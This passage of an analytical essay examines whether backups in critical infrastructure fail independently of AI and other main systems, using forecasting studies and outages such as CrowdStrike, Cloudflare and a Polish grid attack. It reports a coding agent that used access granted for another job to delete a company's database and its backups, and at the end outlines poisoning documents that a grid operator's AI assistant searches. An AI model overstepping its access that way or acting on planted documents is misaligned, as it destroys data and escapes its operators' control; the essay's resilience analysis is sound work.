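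Grid operators' own forecasts were also wrong, though less uniformly. According to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), the California grid operator overestimated demand by 1.28% in April 2019 and by 5.39% in April 2020. Over the same period, Germany went from underestimating demand by 3.51% to overestimating it by 2.49%. The German error got smaller, so the lockdown did not degrade every forecast equally. Comparing two Aprils also cannot separate the effect of the lockdown from that of other changes between them.

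*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) reports that the sudden break in French and German electricity demand during lockdown was hard to capture even when the lockdown dates were supplied afterwards. In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that electricity use at a building complex in central Melbourne did not fully return to its earlier pattern when restrictions ended.

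The lockdowns were a mild test because the forecasts overestimated demand and staff had weeks to correct them by hand. An operator who overestimates demand schedules too many power stations, which wastes money but leaves plenty of supply. A sudden cold snap could make the forecasts underestimate demand and leave staff only hours to notice.

#### Weather beyond the record books

Weather forecasts feed into estimates of electricity demand and wind power, so an error in them can affect many organisations at once. Traditional forecasting models solve physics equations for the movement of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. The AI models are faster and often more accurate on average.

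Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over the whole of 2020, the AI models mostly beat the European weather centre's physics-based model. But they did worse than it when heat, cold or wind at a place on land broke the local record for that month, which happened 162,751 times for heat alone. The further a heat record exceeded the old one, the more the AI models underestimated it. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) summarises an earlier test with a similar result, in which an AI model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most powerful class.

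*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) points out that the three models in the earlier study each issue a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 °C or 44 °C, the best forecast under that training is 41 °C. A researcher who then looks only at the days that reached 44 °C will find the forecast three degrees too low, even though nothing is wrong with it. Underestimates that grow with the size of the record therefore do not prove that a model cannot go beyond its data.

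Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four newer AI systems that give a range of outcomes with probabilities against the European centre's physics-based equivalent, using records broken in 2022. The AI systems did better on heat and cold at nearly every forecast length, including for records broken by wide margins. Their advantage on wind faded as the records became more extreme. Their lead on heat grew partly because the physics-based system predicted extreme heat records too often.

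Two other studies from the same month largely agree. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that probabilistic AI models missed far fewer heat records than the physics-based system, although it does not rule out that they have limits on events outside their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds that, across 178 tropical cyclones, AI models already in operational use improve on the physics-based system in several respects.

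We can no longer assume that AI weather models break down in record-breaking conditions, which is good news about Q. The October studies provide much less evidence about β, because they compare accuracy without testing whether the AI systems miss the same events. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models' predictions of records correlate with one another, and concluded that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. But correct predictions also correlate, and those of two perfect forecasters would correlate completely, so a better test would compare only the misses.

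All four systems in the October study by Van Velthoven and colleagues learned from ERA5, the European centre's reconstruction of past weather. A flaw in ERA5 could affect all of them, and a tester who also checked their forecasts against ERA5 might never notice. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020, they found that changing only the data used to check them could reverse the ranking of the models.

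### Would people or physics do better?

Defenders of AI can reasonably reply that every alternative has shared errors too. The 1986 experiment involved no AI. Spiro found that before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters on Metaculus went wrong in much the same subject areas as the language models did later, with a correlation of 0.87, although that figure rests on only five subject areas. An exhausted human operator is not necessarily an independent backup either. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI in critical infrastructure struggles with crises that exceed its training assumptions, but they add that stress and information overload also degrade human judgement.

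*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats independence as a property of a pair. The same checker may be independent of one system and closely tied to another, so it makes little sense to ask whether people or machines are more independent in general. During the lockdowns, an operator who read the news knew something that the forecasting models did not, and was therefore a useful check on all of them. An older statistical forecast with the usual inputs would have been a poor check. But Ghanem notes that people lose their independence when they read the machine's verdict before forming a view.

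Physics-based weather models look promising to pair with AI models because the two can err in opposite directions. On extreme heat, the older AI models predicted temperatures that were too low, while the physics-based ensemble predicted records too often. But the two kinds of model are not fully independent. The ERA5 dataset combines observations with a physics-based model, so AI models trained on it can inherit that model's errors.

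Another reply is that voting among diverse systems works even when their failures are correlated. The experiments with code support this, and voting is sensible where several systems can run side by side. But most backups sit idle until the main system stops, and an AI that produces a confident wrong forecast keeps running, so nothing prompts anyone to switch over. An operator could run the backup alongside the main system and have staff investigate whenever the two disagree, much as the Swedish railway turned its signals red. This catches errors that only one system makes early on, but when both make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to investigate.

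Most of the evidence concerns language models answering questions or writing short programs, so its correlations are a poor basis for estimating β for two grid controllers. Language models share much of their training data, which comes from the internet, whereas infrastructure software often learns from local data. A demand forecaster for Texas, for example, is trained on different winters from one for Finland. The results apply most directly to products built on language models, such as control-room assistants and tools that translate emergency calls. The lockdown studies are more relevant to numerical forecasting, but there are few of them and most are several years old.

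That is enough to reject the assumption that a backup from a different supplier will fail independently of the main system, but it does not measure how dependent the failures of any real main system and its backup are.

### A direct test on infrastructure software

An operator could get a much better idea of whether its own two systems fail independently by testing them. For example, a grid company could test its AI demand forecaster and the second forecaster it keeps in reserve.

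1. **Define failure in advance.** It should be something that matters in operation. A forecast might fail if it underestimates demand by more than the reserve the grid normally holds. An error of the same size in the safe direction should not count.

2. **Assemble ordinary and extreme cases.** The extreme set could include historical cold snaps and the 2020 lockdowns, along with simulated events such as the loss of weather data. The tester has to keep these events out of the training data, because a model that has already seen the lockdown will not show how it would handle the next surprise.

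3. **Run both systems on identical cases.** Staff should not correct either forecast during the run. In a separate exercise, operators could make their own judgements before seeing what the AI predicted.

4. **Count the joint failures.** Ghanem proposes a ratio for software that writes code and software that checks it, and the same idea works here:

ρ = P(both fail) ÷ (P(main fails) × P(backup fails))

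To test whether two systems fail independently, an operator can divide the number of joint failures by the number expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means that the systems tend to fail together. Suppose the main forecaster fails in 50 of 1,000 extreme cases and the backup fails in 40. If the failures were independent, both systems would be expected to fail in two cases. If both fail in 20, the ratio is 10, and the backup fails in 40% of the cases in which the operator needs it.

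5. **Repeat the test with a different kind of backup.** This might be a fixed rule, a physics-based weather forecast or a team of operators with a telephone. A cruder method that fails in 80 cases, but in only four of those where the AI fails, would be the better backup, even though it is the worse forecaster.

The tester should report ordinary and extreme cases separately, because a pooled figure depends heavily on how many of each the tester happened to include, and the extreme cases matter most for a catastrophe fallback. The exercise covers only the systems' judgement, so it would not reveal whether both forecasters run in the same data centre or whether an attacker could trigger the same flaw in both.

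No test of this kind can certify that two systems are independent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates such software requires. Testing is difficult even at much higher failure rates. To be 95% confident that two systems fail together less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester would need about 30,000 independent cases with no joint failures. The lockdowns supply thousands of hours of data, but they are one event. A few dozen well-chosen disasters could still expose a badly dependent pair, so the test is worth running before relying on the backup.

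## Shared dependencies behind systems that look separate

Two forecasters could pass that test and still stop at the same moment because they run in the same data centre. Such links matter for the third premise of the argument for low-tech fallbacks, that catastrophes trigger the causes of failure a main system shares with its backup. An attacker can look for such a link, and several accidents and storms have hit one by chance.

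### How separate systems come to share parts

Electricity is the most familiar shared dependency. A phone company and a power company have different owners, but phone masts need power, and the crews who repair power lines need phones. Batteries at the masts keep them running for a few hours after the power fails.

Other links are harder to see. Two phone companies may lease cables in the same trench, where one excavator can cut both. Two software suppliers may rent servers in the same cloud data centre. Their products may use the same published algorithm to check that an update is genuine, or run alongside the same company's security software.

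Clocks can also be a shared dependency. Time signals from navigation satellites keep many phone masts' transmissions in step and let grid operators compare measurements from distant substations. A good local clock can stay accurate enough for hours or days without the signal, so a short loss does little harm. In May 2024 the strongest solar storm in about two decades disrupted the satellite guidance that many American farmers use to steer tractors during planting season, but power grids largely coped. In a more severe storm, a backup that needs precise time might lose it just when the grid fails.

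Digitisation adds such links in small steps, usually for good reasons. Washington State used to route emergency calls through about ten switches inside the state. In 2009 it began moving to an internet-based system, and by 2014 a hub in Colorado was choosing the call centre for each call, with a single backup hub in Florida. According to the US communications regulator's report *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (FCC, 2014), this consolidation lowered costs for CenturyLink, the phone company the state had a contract with. CenturyLink had a contract with Intrado, which owned both hubs. The call centres had no contract with Intrado, so a county that listed its own suppliers would have included CenturyLink and missed the hub.

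The table below compares seven cases. Whether a failure counts as common-mode or a cascade depends on which systems one looks at. When a hub fails, the failure cascades to the call centres that depend on it, but for two neighbouring call centres that back each other up, the same event is a common-mode failure. Where possible, the labels refer to the systems that people expected to fail separately.

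| Case | What looked independent | What they shared | Type of failure | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German solar power, 2011 | Hundreds of thousands of solar systems | One shut-off frequency | Common-mode, but engineers found the danger in time | Everything |
| US emergency calls, April 2014 | Call centres and their neighbours | One routing hub | Common-mode | Call centres with newer connections |
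| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Computers in unrelated organisations | One security update | Common-mode | Macs, Linux machines and offline PCs |
| Blue Yonder, November 2024 | Competing grocers | One supplier's servers | Common-cause | Morrisons' frozen and long-life warehouses |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Many separate power stations | One network's voltage | Cascade | Hospital generators |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Unrelated websites | One file, sent to every server | Common-cause, then a cascade | Some sites on Cloudflare's older software |
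| Coding agent, 2026 | A database and its backups | One cloud account | Common-mode | A copy three months old |

### Identical settings

Until 2011, German rules required solar systems to disconnect immediately when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, a sign of too much supply. The rule made sense for a single system, but Germany had installed so many that about 9 gigawatts could have disconnected simultaneously on a sunny day, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi). The whole European grid's reserves could cover a loss of only about 3 gigawatts.

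Engineers had tested inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, one at a time. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* points out that no test of a single inverter could have revealed the danger. DNV is a consultancy that sells system tests, but its point is hard to dispute, since every inverter was doing what the rules required. DNV adds that the inverters could also have reconnected together once the frequency recovered, pushed it back over the limit and disconnected again.

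This is the clearest example of the third premise, because the shared setting did no harm for years and would have done harm only after another large fault had pushed the frequency up.

The repair was fairly cheap. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by a German forum for grid standards, estimated that refitting about 315,000 systems would cost 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 560 euros each. Technicians had to visit most of them. One remedy was to give systems different shut-off frequencies, which provided diversity without the need to buy different equipment. pv Europe reports that the older systems above ten kilowatts now have these varied settings. Spreading 9 gigawatts evenly over ten settings, for instance, would put 0.9 gigawatts at each, well within the reserve.

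BMWi found the same fault at low frequency. If the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, plants with a capacity of 27 gigawatts, including wind farms and small hydroelectric plants, would disconnect and worsen the shortage. The government set out to change the settings at about 21,000 more sites. AI products could recreate the problem if they ship with the same default settings. For example, home batteries that all follow one price forecast might start charging in the same minute.

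### Shared hubs

The Colorado hub numbered each emergency call using a counter that Intrado had programmed with a maximum. The counter reached that maximum shortly before midnight on 9 April 2014, and the hub stopped assigning lines to call centres that used an older type of connection. Many callers heard a busy signal. The fault affected 81 call centres in seven states, serving more than 11 million people, for up to six hours. More than 6,600 calls never got through, though apparently nobody died as a result.

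A call centre that loses its lines normally sends its calls to a neighbour, but many of the neighbours used the same hub, so this would not have helped. Intrado's other hub, in Miami, was working the whole time, but the fault in Colorado did not trigger an automatic switchover, and staff overlooked thousands of minor alarms. When they switched to Miami by hand at about six in the morning, service came back almost at once.

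The Miami hub may have kept running partly by luck. Intrado later raised the counter's limit at both hubs, which suggests that Miami's counter had also been climbing towards a limit. If the two hubs had split the calls evenly, they might have stopped within hours of each other.

Calls that did not pass through the hub were unaffected. TCS, a contractor for the phone and internet company Comcast, noticed a problem, and the two companies sent Comcast's emergency calls to a separate response centre. In northern California, the fault stopped calls from two mobile networks, but landlines used a different system. A partial failure like this is easy to miss because some calls still arrive, and the call centres there learned of the outage only when FCC staff contacted them during the investigation.

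After the failure, Intrado added an alarm that goes off when the share of successful calls drops for any reason. It also made the system send a call to the other hub if the first cannot process it. The FCC later announced that CenturyLink had agreed to pay a fine of $16 million and Intrado $1.4 million.

Intrado's customers suffered because nothing switched over, but automatic switching carries risks too. *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about how complex systems fail, also discusses an October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud service. Automatic health checks marked working servers as faulty and took them out of use, which contributed to the disruption for Amazon's customers. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off the automatic switching.

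The Blue Yonder attack shows that a failure at a shared supplier can affect its customers differently. On 21 November 2024, ransomware disrupted the servers Blue Yonder uses to run software for its customers. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* reported on 26 November that Sainsbury's had its service back, while Morrisons was still using backup systems for fresh food. Morrisons' warehouses for frozen and long-life goods were unaffected, according to a company statement in Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024).

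Tesco and Asda are also Blue Yonder customers, according to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*, but early reports named only Morrisons and Sainsbury's among the big British grocers affected. Tesco and Asda may have been using the software that Blue Yonder runs in a public cloud, where it saw no suspicious activity. This is a guess, because the company refused to disclose how many customers the attack had hit. If it is right, a regulator assessing whether two grocers could fail together needs to know whose servers they use as well as whose software.

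Morrisons' backup worked, but not as well as the original system. According to Computer Weekly, the grocer said the outage had disrupted the flow of goods to its shops, and its suppliers told reporters they could not fulfil deliveries. Shoppers could still buy food, so this was a much milder event than the word "ransomware" suggests.

### Updates that reach everyone at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running its software. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file's format had 21 fields, but the software on each computer supplied only 20 values to check against them. This did no harm for months because every earlier file accepted any value in the 21st field. The new file required the software to check the 21st value, so the software read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

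CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In that time, the update hit an estimated 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

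The best measurements of the CrowdStrike outage come from American hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) on the day of the update. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

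On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, Tully and colleagues counted 128 failures of one kind of connection to patient records, against an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. The timing is persuasive evidence that CrowdStrike was responsible, but a scan from outside cannot prove that it caused each disruption or show whether nurses had a workaround.

Security software is especially awkward to share because a backup computer needs protection as much as the main one does. A hospital with two Windows servers, both online and both running CrowdStrike, could have lost both. A spare laptop that was switched off for the 78 minutes when the faulty file was being distributed would have been fine. Some customers had deliberately stayed one or two versions behind the latest release as a precaution. This didn't protect them, because the option covered only full versions of the software and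 the faulty file was delivered through a faster channel.

CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose when to accept them. If it had first sent this one to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. An operator can also put its main system and its backup in different stages, so that one of them is always running files that have already run elsewhere without causing a crash. Waiting is also risky, because a machine that skips updates keeps its old flaws, and people with AI tools now find software flaws very quickly.

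#### A file for a machine-learning model

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, had a similar accident on 18 November 2025 (described in detail in Cloudflare, 2025). It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model scores each visitor on a list of traits, called features, and Cloudflare sends a new list to its whole network every few minutes to respond to new kinds of bot.

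1. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that built the list began to return duplicate entries.
2. The list, which normally had about 60 features, grew to more than 200.
3. The software that handles web traffic had room for 200. On Cloudflare's newer system it crashed, and visitors saw error pages.
4. Engineers stopped the bad file, sent out an old one and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

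Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one, and the two failed differently. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that block suspected bots blocked real people. Websites on the older version that did not use the score were unaffected. Engineers reduced the damage by sending some internal services back to the older version. Keeping that version gave Cloudflare some diversity, although the bad file reached both.

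The outage then prevented most customers from logging in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that was down. Anyone who wanted to use the panel to route traffic around the problem was probably locked out. The equivalent mistake for a catastrophe fallback would be to keep its startup instructions on a website that depends on the main system.

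The diagnosis was harder because Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time. Some engineers took this as a sign of an attack. Intrado's staff had made a similar mistake in 2014, when they spent hours on a supposed connection with an unrelated outage in Oregon. Systems that fail together may have no shared cause, and a team that assumes they do can lose time.

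### One key to the main system and its backup

AI has directly caused at least one loss of this kind. Druva describes a coding agent that ran into an obstacle in 2026 while doing routine infrastructure work for a software company. It used access rights granted for a different job and deleted the company's production database within nine seconds. The backups were in the same cloud account and were deleted too. The most recent surviving copy was three months old, and staff spent the weekend rebuilding customer records and transactions by hand.

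Druva, which sells separate backup storage, does not name the company or give a source for the story, so the details deserve caution. The mechanism is plausible because the agent's access rights covered the backups as well as the database. A careless employee could have done the same damage, though probably more slowly. In either case, keeping one copy out of reach of every account for the main system would have prevented the loss.

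A utility could make the same mistake by giving one maintenance agent access to both its main and reserve control centres. This would be tempting because the agent's job would include keeping the two identical.

#### Shared cryptography

Equipment from rival manufacturers can also depend on the same mathematics. Before acting on an update or command, many devices check its digital signature, a piece of data that proves who issued it. Two controllers that share no code may use the same published signature algorithm. If somebody learned to forge that algorithm's signatures, both controllers would accept a false update.

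On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026).

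For now this is a possible but vague common cause of failure. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard. The public does not know whether the weaknesses concern signatures. An operator therefore cannot yet tell whether its backup is exposed, but it can list the algorithms its main system and backup use.

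Replacing a cryptographic algorithm in operational technology may take years, because some controllers stay in service for decades and cannot run newer methods. If a utility upgraded one of its two systems first, a single broken algorithm would at least not expose both. Crews can also close breakers by hand without a digital signature, as Ukrainian crews did after the 2015 cyberattack.

### From ordinary days to catastrophes

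Most of these failures happened on uneventful days, so they do not show that a catastrophe would have triggered them. The FCC worries about what it calls "sunny day" outages because they can happen without a storm. On an ordinary day, however, outside help is available. Technicians had to repair many of the crashed CrowdStrike machines one by one and in person, which took days at some organisations even though the roads were open and the phones worked. The same fault in the week after a severe solar storm would have lasted much longer.

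The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was closer to a catastrophe in scale. Investigators for the Spanish government and for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced it to excessive voltage and found no sign of a cyberattack. Voltage rose in southern Spain, and protective equipment disconnected power plants there to save them from damage. Losing those plants raised the voltage further, and more plants disconnected. The whole peninsula lost power within about half a minute. As with the German solar systems, each device was meant to protect its own plant, and the danger came from many of them acting together.

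The phone network failed more slowly because its masts switched to batteries, which ran down over the following hours. Many people lost their mobile connection in the afternoon. Grid operators restored the transmission network in Portugal shortly after midnight and in Spain at about four in the morning.

A backup may be independent of the grid for only a limited time. A mast's battery might last four hours and a hospital's diesel three days, or longer if lorries can still deliver. In a blackout of less than a day, hospital generators can look fully independent. After a nuclear war or a major solar storm, the power might stay off for weeks, and the generators would then depend on usable roads and on refineries and fuel pumps that also need electricity. Operators should check how long each backup can run without the grid.

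Digital links can also make a backup safer in a natural disaster. After a violent windstorm hit the eastern United States in 2012, the FCC concluded that next-generation emergency call systems would probably have reduced the damage to emergency communications. A storm on the coast does not flood a hub in Colorado, which can still send calls to any centre left standing. Moving a service to distant hubs makes it less vulnerable to local weather but more vulnerable to software faults. This may be a good trade for a town that fears hurricanes if it keeps some way to answer calls when the hub stops, but it is a bad one if the town gets rid of its local switch and ignores the added software risk.

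The evidence supports the third premise for some disasters and some links. A large grid disturbance could have set off the German shut-offs, and a long blackout eventually disables anything that runs on batteries. But there is no similar reason to expect a flood to make a call counter reach its limit or cause a faulty field in a security update.

### How much of this involves AI

AI took the damaging action in only one of the seven cases, the deleted database, and the victim was a software company rather than a grid, a grocer or a dispatch centre. At Cloudflare, ordinary code failed while loading the inputs to a machine-learning model, and the model itself made no mistake. CrowdStrike's product contains AI models, but the company states that the faulty file was separate from them. The other four cases were caused by a counter, a fixed threshold, criminals and high voltage.

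These cases are good evidence that separately owned systems can fail through a shared part, but not of how often AI will cause such failures. Famous outages are also a biased sample, so they can't be used to estimate β. Investigators write long reports about hubs that failed, but not about the nights when a neighbouring call centre took over without trouble.

Shared services can also be very reliable. Cloudflare says that it had gone more than six years without another outage that stopped most of its core traffic. Many of its customers would probably fail more often if they ran their own protection, but not all at once. In the beta-factor model, they have accepted a larger share of common-cause failures (β) in exchange for a lower overall probability of failure (Q). That trade-off can be reasonable for a shop, but it is less suitable for a catastrophe fallback, which is meant for occasions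 when many things fail together.

AI seems likely to add the kinds of links that caused these outages. A model that must keep up with changing conditions needs fresh data, and the channel that delivers it can send a bad file to every copy at once, as happened at Cloudflare. Models too large for a local computer need a network connection and a working data centre. Agents are not much use without permission to change things.

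In *SoK*, a 2026 review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that one compromised model could affect every operator that uses it. They describe a chain in which a corrupted forecast leads to a scheduling error, which then sets off protective relays across several systems. They found only 23 sources on how AI failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on AI's new uses in attack and defence. These counts measure published work rather than how often failures occur, and Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on spreading failures is sparse.

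No official investigation published by early December 2026 appears to name AI as the cause of an outage in a power grid, a food network or an emergency phone service. This is consistent with the modest uses of AI in grids and dispatch centres so far. But if most utilities could not reconstruct what their AI did, as Wilden's expert thinks, the lack of such findings is weaker evidence that AI has not caused an outage.

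## Attackers, and AI itself, as the common cause

Most of those outages were accidents, which trigger a shared weakness only by chance, whereas an attacker looks for one. The third premise of the argument for low-tech fallbacks is that catastrophes trigger the causes of failure a main system shares with its backup. This premise should therefore be strongest when someone causes the catastrophe deliberately.

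### Geer's argument, step by step

In *A Rubicon*, Geer reaches a similar conclusion in four steps.

1. Risk grows with dependence, because people lose more when a service they rely on stops.
2. Dependence passes along chains. If ambulances depend on phones and phones depend on the grid, then ambulances depend on the grid, even if nobody has noticed.
3. Extra copies protect against random faults, but every copy repeats the same weakness for an attacker.
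4. Essential functions therefore need alternative mechanisms that do not fail in the same way. For Geer this means keeping a non-digital option and using it continuously.

Geer overstates the first step by claiming that total risk always rises with total dependence. Expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it causes, and dependence mainly affects the loss. A town that scraps its unreliable generators and joins a well-run grid becomes more dependent but may spend fewer hours without power. Geer's argument about habit is better. As security improves, incidents become rarer, people take this as proof of safety, and they come to depend on the system more. The next incident then does more damage, even though the incident count had been steadily improving.

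The second step is sound. When a hub in Colorado failed, it disrupted call centres in Washington State. But people can put breaks in a chain of dependencies. A battery at a phone mast delays the effect of a power cut, and a paper map removes one reason for needing the phone network. Geer himself recommends such breaks and compares them to firebreaks in a forest.

Geer claims in his third step that identical copies have identical flaws, which is hard to dispute. He also makes the bolder claim that extra copies add to the risk against an intelligent opponent. This is true if the attacker needs only one way in, but not if the attacker has to stop every copy.

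Suppose a company has 30 sites, and an intruder has a 5% chance of breaking into each. The chance of getting into at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Geer's bolder claim is correct if all 30 sites share a password. A single break-in then opens them all, so the company has a 79% chance of losing everything, compared with 5% if it had only one site. If each site has its own password, the intruder will probably get into one or two.

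### The attack on Polish power and heat plants

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers broke into at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and damaged the equipment that links them to the grid. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, each site had the same make of firewall, with a login page open to the internet and accounts that needed only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given the attackers access to several.

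Once inside, the attackers worked through the devices in order of network address, apparently with some automation. Most of the farms had Hitachi controllers, and others had Mikronika controllers. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto the Hitachi devices, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on the Mikronika ones. Having two manufacturers did not protect the farms, because both sets of controllers still had their factory passwords. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also describes default passwords as a weakness not limited to particular vendors.

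A much simpler form of diversity did work. Some of the operator computers had a different administrator password. The attackers tried to break it, failed, and left those computers undamaged.

The attack also defeated a backup. Substations of this type have a main communication link and a reserve link over the mobile network. Both links served the same controller, so neither was any use once the attackers had wrecked it. The network companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely.

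Even so, the farms kept generating electricity and the grid stayed stable. CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid at the time. The outcome supports Geer's third step, and his first step helps explain why it was mild, because Poland did not depend heavily on those 30 farms. The result could be different with more sites. Germany's solar systems, for example, could have disconnected 9 gigawatts through one shared setting.

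Polish network companies also typically require substations to communicate with their control rooms through simple serial links, which make it harder for an intruder in a substation to get any further.

On the same day, attackers tried to wipe the computers of a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They sent out their program through the tool administrators use to push settings to every machine, a shared channel well suited to an attack. Security software on the machines detected the program and blocked it. This software was the same type of product as CrowdStrike's, so a shared component can be worth having even though it can also be a common cause of failure.

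Attackers did disrupt a smaller heat plant, which serves 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that they reached it through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. They shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and customers kept their heating. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route, but found that the same settings were common among Polish organisations with similar networks.

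CERT Polska blames the attack on a group linked to Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). This disagreement does not change which weaknesses the attackers used.

### Isolating and restoring the copies

One possible objection to Geer is that identical copies still help if operators can isolate and restore them in time. Geer considers the extreme version of this argument, in which repair is instant, and suspects that it is circular. Instant repair would need full automation, which creates another dependence.

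Most services do not need instant repair, however. Restoring a copy is good enough if

time to isolate it + time to close the attacker's way in + time to restart it < time people can manage without it

A house in a Polish winter might stay habitable for a day or so without heating, while a grain store could go weeks without its computers. The smaller heat plant met this condition comfortably.

Closing the attackers' way in is usually the hardest part of recovery. A restored copy has the same flaw as the original, so the attackers can return. At the smaller plant, the investigation that found their route took more than three months. Operators who don't know the route can cut off all remote access, but only if the system works without it. Attackers can also slow the restart. At the wind and solar farms, they changed the passwords on communication devices and gave the devices unreachable network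 addresses so that repairs would take longer.

The reply therefore holds for a single attack on a service whose restoration can be delayed, but it is much weaker for repeated attacks.

### What AI changes for the attacker

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber's essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, found numerous flaws in web browsers and operating systems. Such software runs almost everywhere, so a main system and its backup may well use the same programs. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws, but one flaw present in both systems could be enough to compromise both.

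Anthropic kept most of the details private. Through Project Glasswing, it offered more than 150 companies and the US government $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their own systems with Mythos before the model's public release. Faulhaber welcomes the programme but warns that when a company keeps such findings to itself, other critical networks stay vulnerable.

Utilities are in a worse position than most software users because they can rarely stop their equipment to test and install a fix. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), Siemens Energy, which supplies power companies, says AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while a utility takes months to recover. The gap is real, though the claim comes from a supplier and compares the start of an attack with the end of a repair.

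Making flaws cheaper to find also weakens diversity, one of the defences Geer recommends. Diversity works because attackers have to find a separate flaw in each product. Suppose finding one costs $100,000 in expert time, so that attacking three different products costs $300,000. If AI cuts the cost per flaw to $10,000, an attacker can break all three for $30,000, less than one used to cost. Using three different pieces of software therefore gives less protection than it did. A hand-turned valve protects as well as before, because it has no software to exploit. Defenders can use the same AI to find their own flaws first, but this protects them only once they have installed the fixes.

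Breaking into an office computer is still easier than making a power station do something dangerous. Thapa and colleagues note in a 2026 review that attacks on operational technology require knowledge of the particular site, its physical process and its safety limits. They found better evidence of AI helping human attackers than of AI compromising infrastructure by itself. Their search ended in January 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so this reassurance will soon be out of date.

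#### A large attack across sectors

In the CSIS essay, Faulhaber imagines an AI-enabled attack on many sectors at once in 2030. Power fails over a wide area, people cannot get money, food or petrol, aircraft are grounded, and hospitals begin to run out of backup power. Faulhaber gives no probability for this, and argues that it is plausible mainly because Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert hacking tasks in simulated exercises run by the AI Security Institute. Succeeding at simulated tasks is very different from succeeding against banks, airports and power stations at the same time, each with its own equipment and defenders.

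The essay is most useful on coordination. Faulhaber expects the attack to degrade digital communications, and points out that CISA, which would coordinate the national response, has no clear authority to direct other agencies. Although the essay strongly favours defensive AI, CSIS therefore recommends a physical operations centre as a fallback, where officials from the agencies, the armed forces and local government can coordinate in person.

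Thapa and colleagues, most of whose work concerns how such an attack would unfold, divide the risk into five "dynamics". Their own example, a grid operator with an AI assistant that searches manuals and notices from suppliers, shows what each one means:

1. Capability emergence: AI helps an attacker to prepare the attack, for instance by writing a convincing false notice.
2. Infiltration pathways: the notice gets into the documents that the assistant searches.
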